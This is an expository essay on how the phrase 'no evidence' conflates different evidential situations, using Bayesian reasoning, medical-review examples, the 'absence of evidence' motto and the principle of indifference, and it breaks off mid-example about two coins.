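# Can a lack of evidence be stated neutrally? How the wording of "no evidence" favours one hypothesis

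## What can "there is no evidence" mean?

"There is no evidence that X" is a common sentence in medicine, science journalism, law and public debate, where X might be a drug's benefit, a virus's way of spreading or a suspect's guilt. Literally, it means only that supporting evidence is missing. To judge how far to believe X, a reader also needs to know whether anyone has searched for evidence, how thorough the search was, and what turned up instead. The subject draws on epistemology (the theory of knowledge), statistics, linguistics and the psychology of reasoning. It also raises the practical question of whether a writer can report a lack of evidence without pushing the reader towards X or away from it.

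Medical writers use the phrase almost automatically. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words*, Braithwaite (2013) counted 3,055 uses of "there is no evidence to suggest" in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, and criticised the phrase as "ambiguous while seeming precise". (EBM is evidence-based medicine, the movement to ground treatment in formal studies.) Braithwaite pointed out that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street prevents deaths. That statement is technically correct, because nobody has run the study, but it is absurd as advice.

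### Five situations behind one sentence

In *The language of evidence*, Janet Salisbury of the Australian firm Biotext presents conclusions from published medical reviews alongside the studies they were based on. Three of these conclusions use almost the same words.

| Topic | Published wording | Studies behind it | Salisbury's plain version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright light therapy for sleep problems after 60 | "no evidence to support the benefits" | None | No research on the issue |
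| Dietary fibre and bowel polyps | "currently no evidence to suggest" | Five randomised trials, 4,349 people | Plenty of evidence, no significant effect |
| Supplements and age-related eye disease | "no evidence to date" | Two randomised trials, both too small | The trials could not measure an effect |

The light therapy example comes from *Bright light therapy for sleep problems in adults aged 60+* (2002), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The reviewers searched the literature for trials and found none. No trial had yet tested the effect itself. This happens often. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) counted 376 Cochrane reviews with no included studies in August 2010, 8.7% of the active ones. Researchers can fill such a gap at any time. HealthDay's *Light therapy improves sleep among seniors, study finds*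 describes a recent study in which older people who got more light slept better.

The supplement trials were a weak search that found nothing. They studied macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and so few participants developed it that the trials could easily have missed a real benefit. Their detection rate, the probability that a search finds supporting evidence if the claim is true, was low. More trials followed, and *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for age-related macular degeneration?* covers five, with 76,756 participants. The reviewers pooled the four that bear on vitamin E and overall risk, found no difference between the groups, and rated the certainty of that result as high. An editor could have kept the phrase "no evidence" throughout, even though it first described a weak search and later a strong one.

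Fibre is closer to a case of a strong search that found nothing. According to *Clinical Inquiries*, a medical question-and-answer article, people who ate more fibre were 1.04 times as likely as the comparison group to develop at least one new polyp. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.95 to 1.13, which allows for a reduction of about 5% but not much more. But when Yao, Suo and colleagues (2017) updated the review in *Dietary fibre for the prevention of recurrent colorectal adenomas and carcinomas*, they warned that many participants had dropped out and that polyps are only a stand-in for cancer, the outcome that matters. The conclusion Salisbury quotes is also about the "incidence or recurrence" of polyps, but the trials enrolled people who had already had polyps and tested recurrence. The same "no evidence" therefore covered recurrence,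 which researchers had tested at length, and incidence, which these trials did not address.

Sometimes there is evidence on both sides. ARIIA's *Light therapy*, a summary from an Australian aged-care research organisation, reports that some studies of people with dementia support the treatment and others do not. It also describes one review that found light may worsen agitation and another that found no connection. Anyone who writes "no evidence" about such a literature can only mean that the findings do not give a clear answer. The findings need not balance exactly, and most mixed literatures probably lean a little to one side.

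Finally, there may be evidence against the claim. *Clinical Inquiries* also reports a trial of ispaghula husk, a fibre supplement, in which 29.3% of the people who took it had new polyps after three years, compared with 20.2% of those who did not. "There is no evidence from this trial that ispaghula prevents polyps" would be true but would hide that the result pointed towards harm. The evidence for harm is modest, since the confidence interval only just excludes "no difference", but it counts against a benefit.

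Braithwaite worried that doctors and insurers confuse these situations when they make decisions. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which grades medical services, has one grade for treatments with inconclusive evidence and another for treatments that studies have shown to be useless. "There is no evidence to suggest" could describe either, so a decision-maker can refuse a promising treatment that nobody has tested properly, believing that it was tested and failed.

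### What counts as evidence

The street-crossing example works only because doctors often use "evidence" in a restricted sense, for findings that meet their field's standard. Braithwaite defines this standard as formal hypothesis testing in an adequately powered study (one large enough to detect the effect). Courts also use the word in a restricted sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that a witness generally may not repeat what somebody said outside court to prove that it was true, though people rely on such hearsay every day.

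The probabilistic sense of "evidence" is much wider. *Rational Evidence* (Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace) defines evidence as any observation whose likelihood depends on whether the hypothesis is true. *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with a police commissioner who tells a friend, in confidence, who runs organised crime in the city. No court would imprison the man on that basis, but the friend would still be foolish to insult him. Yudkowsky does not fault the court, because if a commissioner's word were enough to jail people, the power would attract corruption and more and more innocent people would go to prison. A restricted standard can serve an institution well and still be a poor guide to what is probably true.

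Parachutes are the standard example. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched four medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes in jumps from more than 100 metres, and found none. The paper is a deadpan satire on colleagues who accept only randomised trials. It notes that some people have survived falls from over 10,000 metres without a parachute, and that people who jump without one may differ from other people in their psychiatric health. There was no evidence in the restricted sense that parachutes save lives, but there was an enormous amount in the probabilistic sense, from physics and from what happens to falling bodies, and nobody doubted the effect.

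*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) reports a trial that randomised 23 volunteers to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The trial found no significant benefit from parachutes because the aircraft were small, stationary and on the ground (ENTtoday, 2019). So even by the restricted standard, the position has shifted from "nobody has looked" to "somebody looked and found nothing", but this is no reason to trust parachutes less.

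In the wide sense, there seems to be some evidence about almost every claim. A commenter on the forum post *There is no no evidence* could not think of a relevant example in which no published paper bore on the claim. If that is right, "no evidence" is nearly always false in the probabilistic sense, and a speaker who says it sincerely must have a narrower standard in mind, usually without naming it.

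### Alexander's diagnosis

In December 2021 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against using the phrase "no evidence" in science journalism. He wrote that communicators use it both for a claim that is "super plausible" but unchecked and for a claim that "hard-and-fast evidence" shows to be false (quoted in CAV, 2021, *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'*). Readers who were told there was "no evidence" that the coronavirus spread between humans, and learned a month later that it commonly did, then had little reason to feel reassured when told there was "no evidence" that vaccine complications had killed 45,000 people.

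The diagnosis is right about the harm, but it conflates whether anyone has checked a claim with how believable the claim was to begin with. Alexander's two kinds of claim differ in both. Plenty of far-fetched claims go unchecked, and some believable ones fail when researchers test them. For example, Smith and Pell recall that observational studies led doctors to expect hormone replacement therapy to protect women's hearts, until randomised trials showed that it raised the risk of heart disease. The five situations concern only the checking, so a reader also needs to know how believable the claim was beforehand.

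In *Law of No Evidence*, a reply to Alexander, Mowshowitz instead places the ambiguity between "this is false" and "no peer-reviewed randomised trial has proved this", and calls the shift from one to the other deliberate manipulation. Several commenters disagreed, attributing it to honest confusion or a wish to sound authoritative. The motive affects who is to blame but not what a reader can safely infer.

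### Putting numbers on it

Probability theory distinguishes a claim's prior probability, which is how probable it is before someone takes a given observation into account, from its posterior probability, which is how probable it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The *Legal Concept of Evidence* entry gives an example in which the police find the perpetrator's blood at a crime scene, and it is type A. The accused has type A blood, as does half of the suspect population. The blood at the scene was certain to be type A if the accused is guilty, and had a one-half chance of being type A if the accused is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2.

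Suppose that the other facts of the case had made guilt 20% probable. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false: here 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

so the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which is a probability of one third. Had every possible suspect had type A blood, the ratio would have been 1, and the probability of guilt would have stayed at 20%.

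A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the odds of a hypothesis, and a failed search often has such a ratio. Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives an example. A newspaper reported "no evidence" on whether the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was less lethal than Delta. In fact, one study had failed to reject the hypothesis of no difference. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the consensus probability that Omicron was less lethal dropped from 72% to 63%. If the study alone caused the drop, the forecasters treated it as having a likelihood ratio of about two thirds. That ratio is evidence against the claim, but the forecasters still considered the claim more likely true than false, and their forecast soon rose to 80%.

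### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral statement about missing evidence may want any of three different things.

Neutral evidence consists of findings with a likelihood ratio of 1. The parachute trial is a pure case: people who step off a parked aircraft will be fine whether or not parachutes work at altitude, so the result favours neither side. (Strictly, such a finding is not evidence at all in the probabilistic sense. Some legal scholars think that this counts against the definition, since courts do admit facts that fit both sides' stories, such as a drive to a town where the accused either committed a murder or visited his mother.)

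Evidence that favours neither side has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the prior unchanged rather than moving it to even odds, a probability of one half. The probability for the suspect stays at 20%, and confidence in parachutes stays close to certainty.

Neutral wording shifts a reader's belief only as far as the reported facts warrant. If the fibre trials are good evidence against a benefit, a neutral report of them should make readers more doubtful. Writers can get the facts right and still get the wording wrong. *Does TENS Reduce the Intensity of Acute and Chronic Pain?*, an appraisal of 169 reviews of electrical nerve stimulation, found that many reviewers summed up inconclusive data in the style of "might be effective, despite a paucity of data". The same data would have supported "might be ineffective" equally well.

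The light-therapy sentence shows that a statement can be neutral in only one sense. In 2002 the reviewers knew that no trials in people over 60 existed. Unless researchers had avoided running them because they suspected the answer, the absence of trials was about as likely whether or not the therapy worked, so it was close to neutral as evidence. But this did not mean that the therapy had even odds of working. The same reviewers mentioned promising results in other groups of people with sleep-timing problems, which is a reason to raise the probability, and nothing in the review sets it at one half.

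It is uncertain how the wording affects readers. Braithwaite feared that they would take "there is no evidence to support the benefits" to mean that trials had failed, and so would lower their estimate of the probability of a benefit for no good reason. Salisbury thought that a sentence of almost the same form favours the opposite conclusion, because speaking of evidence for "a beneficial effect" implies that there is a benefit to find. Sotala (2013), in *What we’ve got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence*, imagines a third reaction. The scientist who says "no scientific evidence" means that the method might work but that people should assume for now that it won't, while the layperson hears a snob who refuses to look at obvious results, and goes on believing in the method. All three accounts are the impressions of experienced writers, and none is based on a test of what readers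 infer.

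## When does finding nothing count against a claim?

Taken literally, the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" implies that a failed search should not change the probability of a claim. Philosophers who have examined the motto with probability theory mostly reject this literal reading, but they disagree about how much the error matters.

### The motto and its critics

The earliest known use of the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence comes from an 1895 dispute about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Brewer describes the dispute in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* The leading theories held that glaciers had carried the boulders. Henry Howorth proposed instead that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors. He asked where the moraine was, the bank of sediment that a glacier leaves where its advance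 stops. Thomas Sheppard replied that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that an ice sheet could have existed even without one. He credited the motto to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

Two years later Bell reasoned in the opposite direction. Some geologists thought that drifting ice had dropped the boulders while the land was under the sea. Bell objected that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country. He saw hardly any and concluded that the sea had never been there. The two arguments are compatible if an ice sheet can easily leave no recognisable moraine but a sea could hardly have left so few traces.

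The astronomer Carl Sagan helped to make the motto famous. *Baloney Detection* (Popova, 2014) reproduces a passage in which he uses the motto against the argument from ignorance, which treats a claim as true because nobody has disproved it, or as false because nobody has proved it. One of his examples concludes that UFOs exist because there is no compelling evidence that they are not visiting the Earth. Another concludes that humans are central to the universe because nobody knows of a morally more advanced world. Sagan was right to object to treating a gap in knowledge as settling the matter, but his objection does not show that such a gap never carries any weight.

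Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the motto at a NATO meeting in June 2002. According to the transcript of the *Press Conference* (2002), he said that governments with large intelligence budgets had sometimes learned of important events only years later, in some cases 13, and that threat assessments therefore leave out "unknown unknowns". He offered the motto as another way to phrase this point. Rumsfeld was answering a general question about terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, although *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) presents the remark as a comment on the failure of United Nations inspectors to find such weapons in Iraq. As an answer to that question, the argument is better than its critics allow. If intelligence agencies can miss a major event for a decade, the lack of a report from them is poor evidence that nothing has happened.

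The philosopher Jonathan Adler, whom Stephens quotes, called the motto "false in both detail and in spirit". One of his counterexamples is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog fails to bark during a crime and Holmes infers that the dog knew the culprit. Adler (1997), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, distinguishes this reasoning from the argument from ignorance. Holmes had a reason to expect barking if a stranger had come. A person who believes stories of alien abduction because nobody has disproved them would need a similar reason to think that false stories would have been disproved by now, and usually offers none. Adler thinks that such arguments persuade people by switching between two meanings of "possible". They start from "nothing we know strictly rules this out", which is true of almost anything, and conclude that "this deserves serious consideration".

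Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, likewise defends some of these arguments and calls others fallacious. As Stephens explains it, Walton's test depends on the premise "if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it". Someone who can add that premise may validly conclude from a lack of evidence that the claim is false, but nothing follows if they would have had no evidence even if the claim were true. In most real cases neither condition holds, because a true claim produces evidence only some of the time, so the argument needs probabilities.

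### Why a failed search lowers the probability

Stephens uses the example of a cabin that a bear may have visited. Let H be the claim that a bear came, and E the observation of bear tracks in the snow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person who looks has an 80% chance of seeing tracks if a bear came, and a 10% chance of mistaking something else for tracks if none did.

1. E is more probable if H is true (0.8) than if H is false (0.1), so seeing tracks would support H.
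2. The person either sees tracks or does not. The probability of seeing none is therefore 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if a bear came, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if no bear came.
3. The likelihood ratio for seeing no tracks is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22.
4. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds. If a visit had a prior probability of 50%, it now has a probability of about 18%.

The direction of the change is the same whatever the figures, as long as E is more probable under H than under not-H. The probability of not observing E is 1 minus the probability of observing it, so not observing E is less probable under H than under not-H and must count against H. By what Strevens (2008) calls the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, nobody can design an experiment that might support a hypothesis but could never count against it.

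Yudkowsky derives the same result from a more general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Before anyone looks, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is, must equal the prior:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H once E has been observed. In the bear example, the person has a 45% chance of seeing tracks, which would raise the probability of a visit to 89%, and a 55% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 18%. The weighted average is 50%, the prior. If one outcome would raise the probability, the other must lower it, and a large chance of weak counter-evidence must balance a small chance of strong support.

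People break this rule when they count every outcome in favour of the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life too, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison as proof that she was guilty.

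*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, discusses a congressional hearing in February 1942, shortly before the United States interned Japanese Americans. When a questioner said that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, the California politician Earl Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he took it to suggest that secret saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. Yudkowsky grants that saboteurs might wait. But the absence of sabotage is still more probable if there are no saboteurs, so it must lower the probability that they exist.

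Rumsfeld came close to Warren's argument in January 2003, when inspectors were at work in Iraq. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2003), he said that their failure to find new evidence of weapons programmes "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's non-cooperation". This can be correct, because hiding weapons and having them are different claims. Suppose that before the inspections there was a 60% chance that Iraq had weapons and was hiding them, a 20% chance that it had weapons and would hand them over, and a 20% chance that it had none, and that inspectors would find hidden weapons 30% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of hidden weapons rises from 60% to 68%, because finding nothing rules out a willing handover. But the probability that Iraq has weapons at all falls from 80% to 68%. With these invented figures, finding nothing is evidence that Iraq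 is hiding weapons and also evidence that it has none. A speaker who mentions only the concealment leaves out the evidence against weapons.

### Somebody has to look

Stephens attaches three conditions to the result. The claim must be uncertain, so its prior probability must be below 1. (It must also be above 0, or it could not fall.) The evidence must be genuine, meaning more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. And the person must take all relevant background knowledge into account.

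To illustrate the last condition, Stephens adds a friend who is staying at the cabin and always covers up bear tracks. The snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the smooth snow is no evidence either way. Anyone who knows about the friend but still infers that no bear came has ignored the friend's effect on the snow. If the friend sometimes missed tracks, smooth snow would still be evidence that no bear came, but weaker evidence than if there were no friend.

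Finding nothing is genuine evidence only if somebody searched, because a person who never looks outside has practically no chance of seeing tracks, whether or not a bear came. Stephens therefore reserves "absence of evidence" for cases in which somebody looked and found nothing. In ordinary use the phrase also covers cases in which nobody looked, and much of the disagreement over the motto comes from this difference. Strevens sets aside similar cases when discussing a fossil-hunting expedition. If the truck breaks down on the way, the expedition brings back no fossils, but nobody would count that against the creature's existence.

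Finding nothing can count against a claim even when nobody was deliberately searching. Nobody in "Silver Blaze" was listening for the dog, but loud barking would have woken the two stable lads asleep in the loft. A deliberate search is not always enough, because it may be unable to detect what it is looking for. In a discussion under a blog post about the motto, the mathematician John D. Cook points out that until the twentieth century astronomers had no firm evidence of planets around other stars, and knew that they could not observe such planets. They could therefore learn nothing about whether these planets existed from centuries of seeing none through their telescopes.

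Missing data can hide the same problem. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, imagine a researcher who counts burglaries from insurance claims. People on low incomes are less likely to have insurance, so their burglaries are less likely to be recorded, and a poor neighbourhood may seem to have none. The zero then depends on who could report a burglary as well as on whether one took place.

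### How much a failed search should count

How strongly a failed search counts against a claim depends on the search's detection rate. In the simplest case, a search never produces supporting evidence for a false claim. Finding nothing is then certain if the claim is false and has a probability of 1 minus the detection rate if it is true, so the likelihood ratio for the claim is also 1 minus the detection rate.

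| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio after finding nothing | Posterior if the prior was 0.50 | Posterior if the prior was 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

A review that finds no trials of light therapy belongs in the top row, unless the lack of trials is itself a clue. Trials too small to detect a realistic benefit, such as the early ones of eye supplements, belong nearer the second row, and Altman and Bland (1995) adopted the motto for medical trials. The last column shows that even a thorough search does not determine the posterior on its own. Someone who was 90% sure of a claim should still give it nearly one chance in three after a search that found nothing but had a 95% chance of finding evidence if the claim were true.

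Weak searches can add up. If each has a detection rate of 0.1 and they are independent, 28 failures have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. That is about as strong as one failed search with a detection rate of 0.95. But independence is a strong assumption. If all 28 searches used an instrument with the same blind spot, the later failures would add little to the first.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used this difference in strength to explain the motto's appeal. In a 2009 article that both Strevens and Brewer discuss, Sober considered fossils intermediate in form between two living species. Such a fossil supports the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor, so by the argument above, failing to find one must count against it. But few animals become fossils, and people find few of those fossils. If an expedition had one chance in a thousand of finding an intermediate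 that had lived, its failure would have a likelihood ratio of 0.999 and would lower a prior of 50% only to 49.97%. Sober concluded that the motto is false but often nearly true. Brewer quotes him as saying that when something makes a small difference, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

Strevens finds this reading odd because it means that statisticians, who wear the motto on T-shirts, are advertising something they know to be untrue. Strevens suggests they mean that absence of evidence is not objective evidence of absence. For example, if a particular intermediate creature never lived, nobody can find its fossil, so finding one proves to everyone that it did live, whatever they thought about the chances of fossilisation. How strongly a failed dig counts against the creature's existence depends on how likely the creature was to leave a fossil where the expedition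 dug. That depends on its habitat, habits and predators, and scientists may reasonably disagree about all of these. They can agree that the failure is evidence against the creature's existence, but not on how strong that evidence is. Without that second agreement, Strevens argues, they cannot tell whether the creature probably never existed or whether they have "not looked nearly hard enough".

Strevens offers this as an interpretation and does not defend it. It implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against something's existence unless the searchers have covered every place it could be. Strevens concedes that this may go too far, and it probably does. Researchers can often measure a detection rate, for example by hiding known specimens and counting how many a team recovers. They can also agree on a minimum rate without agreeing on the exact one. If everyone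 accepts that a search had at least a 90% chance of finding the thing if it existed, and could not have raised a false alarm, they must accept a likelihood ratio of 0.1 or less for finding nothing. The objection is strongest for the distant past, where nobody can run such a check.

Brewer describes how geologists face this difficulty in debating when plate tectonics began. Rocks that seem to form only when one plate slides beneath another are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics had not yet started, while others reply that such rocks formed and then eroded or melted back into the Earth. Brewer thinks so much ancient rock has disappeared that the probabilistic approach would give the gap almost no weight, but argues that geologists should treat it as evidence anyway, because doing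 so leads them to investigate how the rocks form and survive.

That is a good reason to investigate, but not to think that Stern is right. Stern's own arguments are about the detection rate. Erosion affects the different kinds of rock differently, so if it had erased the record, their frequencies should not rise and fall together over time as they do. Evidence also survives from before and after a long gap, so it should have survived from the gap too. The missing rocks are strong evidence on the ordinary probabilistic account if these arguments succeed, but otherwise geologists have little more than a research programme.

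### No cases among n

The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of how common a feature could be when researchers have found no examples of it. If they examine n cases and find none, the 95% confidence interval for the feature's frequency runs from 0 to approximately 3/n. Basiri and Brunsdon credit the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

The rule comes from asking how common a feature could be before n blanks in a row became surprising. If the feature's frequency is p, the probability of n blanks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if 1,000 tumours all lack a particular mutation, the upper bound for its frequency is about 0.3%.

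That is good evidence that the mutation is rare and much weaker evidence that it never occurs. A commenter on Cook's post illustrates this with a box of a million marbles. If someone draws 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, and none is black, then by the rule of three there are probably fewer than 3,000 black marbles in the box. But if there were exactly one, the chance of missing it would be 99.9%, so the draws hardly distinguish one black marble from none. The step from rare to absent is easier for animals. As Cook notes in the same discussion, a species needs a minimum population to survive, so good evidence that there are very few dodos is also evidence that there are none.

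The rule assumes that the sample represents the population and that nobody overlooks a case in it. If the researchers recognise only half of the cases in the sample, the upper bound doubles to 6/n. If the data omit whole groups, such as the uninsured households in the burglary example, a larger sample does not solve the problem.

### When nobody has found a good argument

People also draw conclusions from missing arguments. Some atheists, for example, justify their atheism by saying they have never met a good argument for God's existence. Experiments suggest that many people find such inferences acceptable. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, use a probability model to work out when these inferences are legitimate.

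Eva and Hartmann model a person who is unsure how many good arguments exist for a claim, including any that nobody has found yet. They assume that the more good arguments there are, the more probable the claim is and the more likely the person is to have found at least one. They also assume that once the number is known, the person's failure to find any has no further bearing on the claim. Under these assumptions, finding no good argument lowers the probability of the claim.

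Suppose the person thinks three good arguments and none are equally likely. The claim has a probability of 70% if there are three and 30% if there are none, which makes 50% overall. If there are three, the person had a 40% chance of missing them all. After a failed search, the probability that there are none rises from 50% to 71%, and the probability of the claim falls from 50% to 41%.

Here too, finding nothing counts against the claim only if the person has searched. Someone who has never looked is equally likely to have found nothing however many arguments there are, so the probability stays at 50%. The last assumption can also fail. If the claim is that a competent conspiracy exists, its truth would make good arguments for it harder to find, much as the friend at the cabin makes tracks harder to find.

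The most serious difficulty for Eva and Hartmann's model is that it works equally well in reverse. Someone who has found no good argument against God's existence could use it to support belief. Eva and Hartmann accept that this strongly restricts the model, and say that anyone who counts the missing arguments on only one side is generally ignoring relevant evidence. If both searches were equally likely to succeed and both failed, the effects can cancel out.

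Eva and Hartmann allow exceptions, following the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who held that the case against green goblins is that there is no good reason to believe in them. If there could be no separate arguments against goblins, a person who considers only the arguments in favour has overlooked nothing. They admit that extending this to God is controversial. Even the goblin example is less clear than it seems, since most people's confidence that there are no goblins may come more from how improbable goblins were from the start than from any search for arguments.

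### What survives of the motto

The motto is correct when nobody has searched. In Stephens's example, nobody has looked for harmful side effects of a drug, so the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that the drug is safe. The motto is also correct when a search could not have succeeded, and it is close enough to the truth for most purposes when the search had a very low detection rate.

The motto is also correct as a warning against treating a failed search as proof. Cook thinks it would be true if "proof" replaced "evidence", and gives the example of the coelacanth. Scientists knew this fish only from fossils and believed it had been extinct for 65 million years. The lack of living specimens was good evidence of extinction, and biologists were reasonable to rely on it until a fisherman caught a coelacanth in 1938.

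## If there is no evidence either way, how probable is the claim?

Evidence that favours neither side leaves a claim's prior probability unchanged, so the probability of a claim with "no evidence either way" depends on the claim. Many people feel that the phrase implies a particular number, usually one half and sometimes nearly zero. Each number is right for some claims, as two examples from the philosophy of religion illustrate.

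### The stars and the teapot

In a 2014 interview in the New York Times, the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that a lack of evidence for God would be no grounds for atheism. He said that nobody concludes the number of stars is odd just because there is no good evidence that it is even. He thought the "right conclusion would instead be agnosticism." The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci quotes the passage in a hostile reply.

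The interviewer, Gary Gutting, responded with Bertrand Russell's teapot example. In a 1952 essay, which Humanists UK quotes, Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody would think this claim had an even chance of being true, even though it couldn't be disproved.

There is no direct evidence about either claim, because nobody has counted the stars and no telescope could pick out the teapot. The claims differ in probability because of what people already know. Anyone's estimate of the number of stars is uncertain by many billions, so each even number seems practically as probable as the odd number after it. Pairing the numbers in this way gives the even numbers a total probability of about one half. This reasoning relies on knowing that there are very many stars and that nothing makes them come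 in twos. The probability that a stranger's cupboard holds an even number of shoes is much higher than one half, because shoes usually come in pairs.

Background knowledge also makes the teapot improbable. Plantinga agreed that nobody should be agnostic about it, but denied that this is because evidence for it is missing. Somebody would have had to launch the teapot, no country able to do that would waste resources on it, and a launch would have been in the news. In Plantinga's view this is plenty of evidence against the teapot, so the example does not show that a lack of evidence alone justifies disbelief.

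Pigliucci answers that this is Russell's point, because there are similar reasons not to take a supernatural being seriously. He calls himself an atheist in the same sense that he is an "a-unicornist". Biology and the history of the legend give him no reason to believe in unicorns, even though he cannot search the whole universe. He is agnostic about whether the number of stars is even, because the prior for an even number is far higher than the prior for a god.

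Plantinga and Pigliucci therefore agree on how to treat both examples and disagree about the prior for God. Calling the facts about rockets "evidence against the teapot" rather than "the reason for its low prior" makes little difference, because a prior already reflects everything learned earlier. But the choice does affect whether we can say "there is no evidence either way about the teapot", which is true of direct evidence but false in the probabilistic sense.

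In *Reason and Belief in God*, Plantinga gives a simpler example of how background knowledge affects probability. Suppose nobody has seen Feike near water, but we know that he is a Frisian and that nine out of ten Frisians cannot swim. Feike probably cannot swim. But if he is also a lifeguard, and 99 out of 100 Frisian lifeguards can swim, then he probably can.

### Can the prior for God be low before any evidence?

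Pigliucci says little about why a god should have a low prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017) sets out an argument for one. It compares the hypothesis that the physical world came first and produced minds with the hypothesis that a mental world came first and produced physical things. These mirror each other, so they seem equally probable before any evidence. But traditional theism is a very specific version of the second hypothesis, in which the mental world is a single, eternal, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect mind. Each added detail makes the claim less probable because it could be false. If the mind-first hypothesis has a probability of at most one half, and we assume for illustration that a tenth of that belongs to a mind of this kind, traditional theism starts at 5% or less. Absent or evenly balanced evidence would leave that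 probability unchanged.

The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin's case for agnosticism, which the same entry discusses, therefore needs more than the premise that the evidence favours neither side. He adds that there is no firm basis for judging theism or atheism more probable before considering the evidence. He has in mind a broader theism, which asserts only that the universe has an intentional cause that is also the source of love and moral knowledge. He thinks nobody can show that this claim is more specific than its denial.

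The argument for a low prior is stronger against a God defined in detail than against one defined broadly. Its first step is weak, because it treats two hypotheses as equally probable just because they look symmetrical. Adding a third hypothesis, such as that mind and matter have always existed together, would change the probabilities.

### One half of what?

That first step relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing favours one over another. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and criticised it at length. The principle gives sensible answers for a die or for the number of stars, but in other cases the answer depends on how a person divides the possibilities.

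Before anyone had run a trial of light therapy for older people, the principle could give a benefit different probabilities on the same evidence. If the possibilities are "it helps" and "it does not help", a benefit has a probability of one half. If they are "it helps", "it harms" and "it makes no difference", the probability is one third.

The answers can even contradict each other. A University of Pittsburgh course on paradoxes applies the principle to an object of unknown colour. Red and not red each get a probability of one half, and by the same reasoning black gets one half and so does blue. The object can have only one of these colours, so their probabilities cannot total more than 1, yet they add up to 3/2. Dividing "not red" into separate colours would remove the contradiction, but someone must then decide whether scarlet and crimson count as one colour or two.

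Measurable quantities raise the same problem without any vagueness. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz presents an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about their sizes. How probable is it that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less? Schwarz compares treating all lengths as equally probable with treating all volumes as equally probable, which gives a different answer. Doing the same with the area of a face gives a third.

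| Quantity treated as equally likely throughout its range | Full range | Range for sides up to 1 cm | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, since a cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when its volume is at most 1 cm³. Finer divisions do not help, because equal steps in length are unequal steps in volume. A person who learned that a worker sets the side length by spinning a dial would have a reason to choose the first row, but that reason would come from information about the factory. The principle is useful to people who know enough to recognise a real symmetry, but someone who knows nothing about the situation cannot tell which symmetry is real.

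### Two coins

Even when one half is the right probability, it can rest on very different amounts of evidence. If one coin of unknown bias had never been tossed, and another had landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, most people would give each a 50% chance of landing heads on a new toss.

The difference appears when more evidence arrives. If every possible bias was equally probable at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row.

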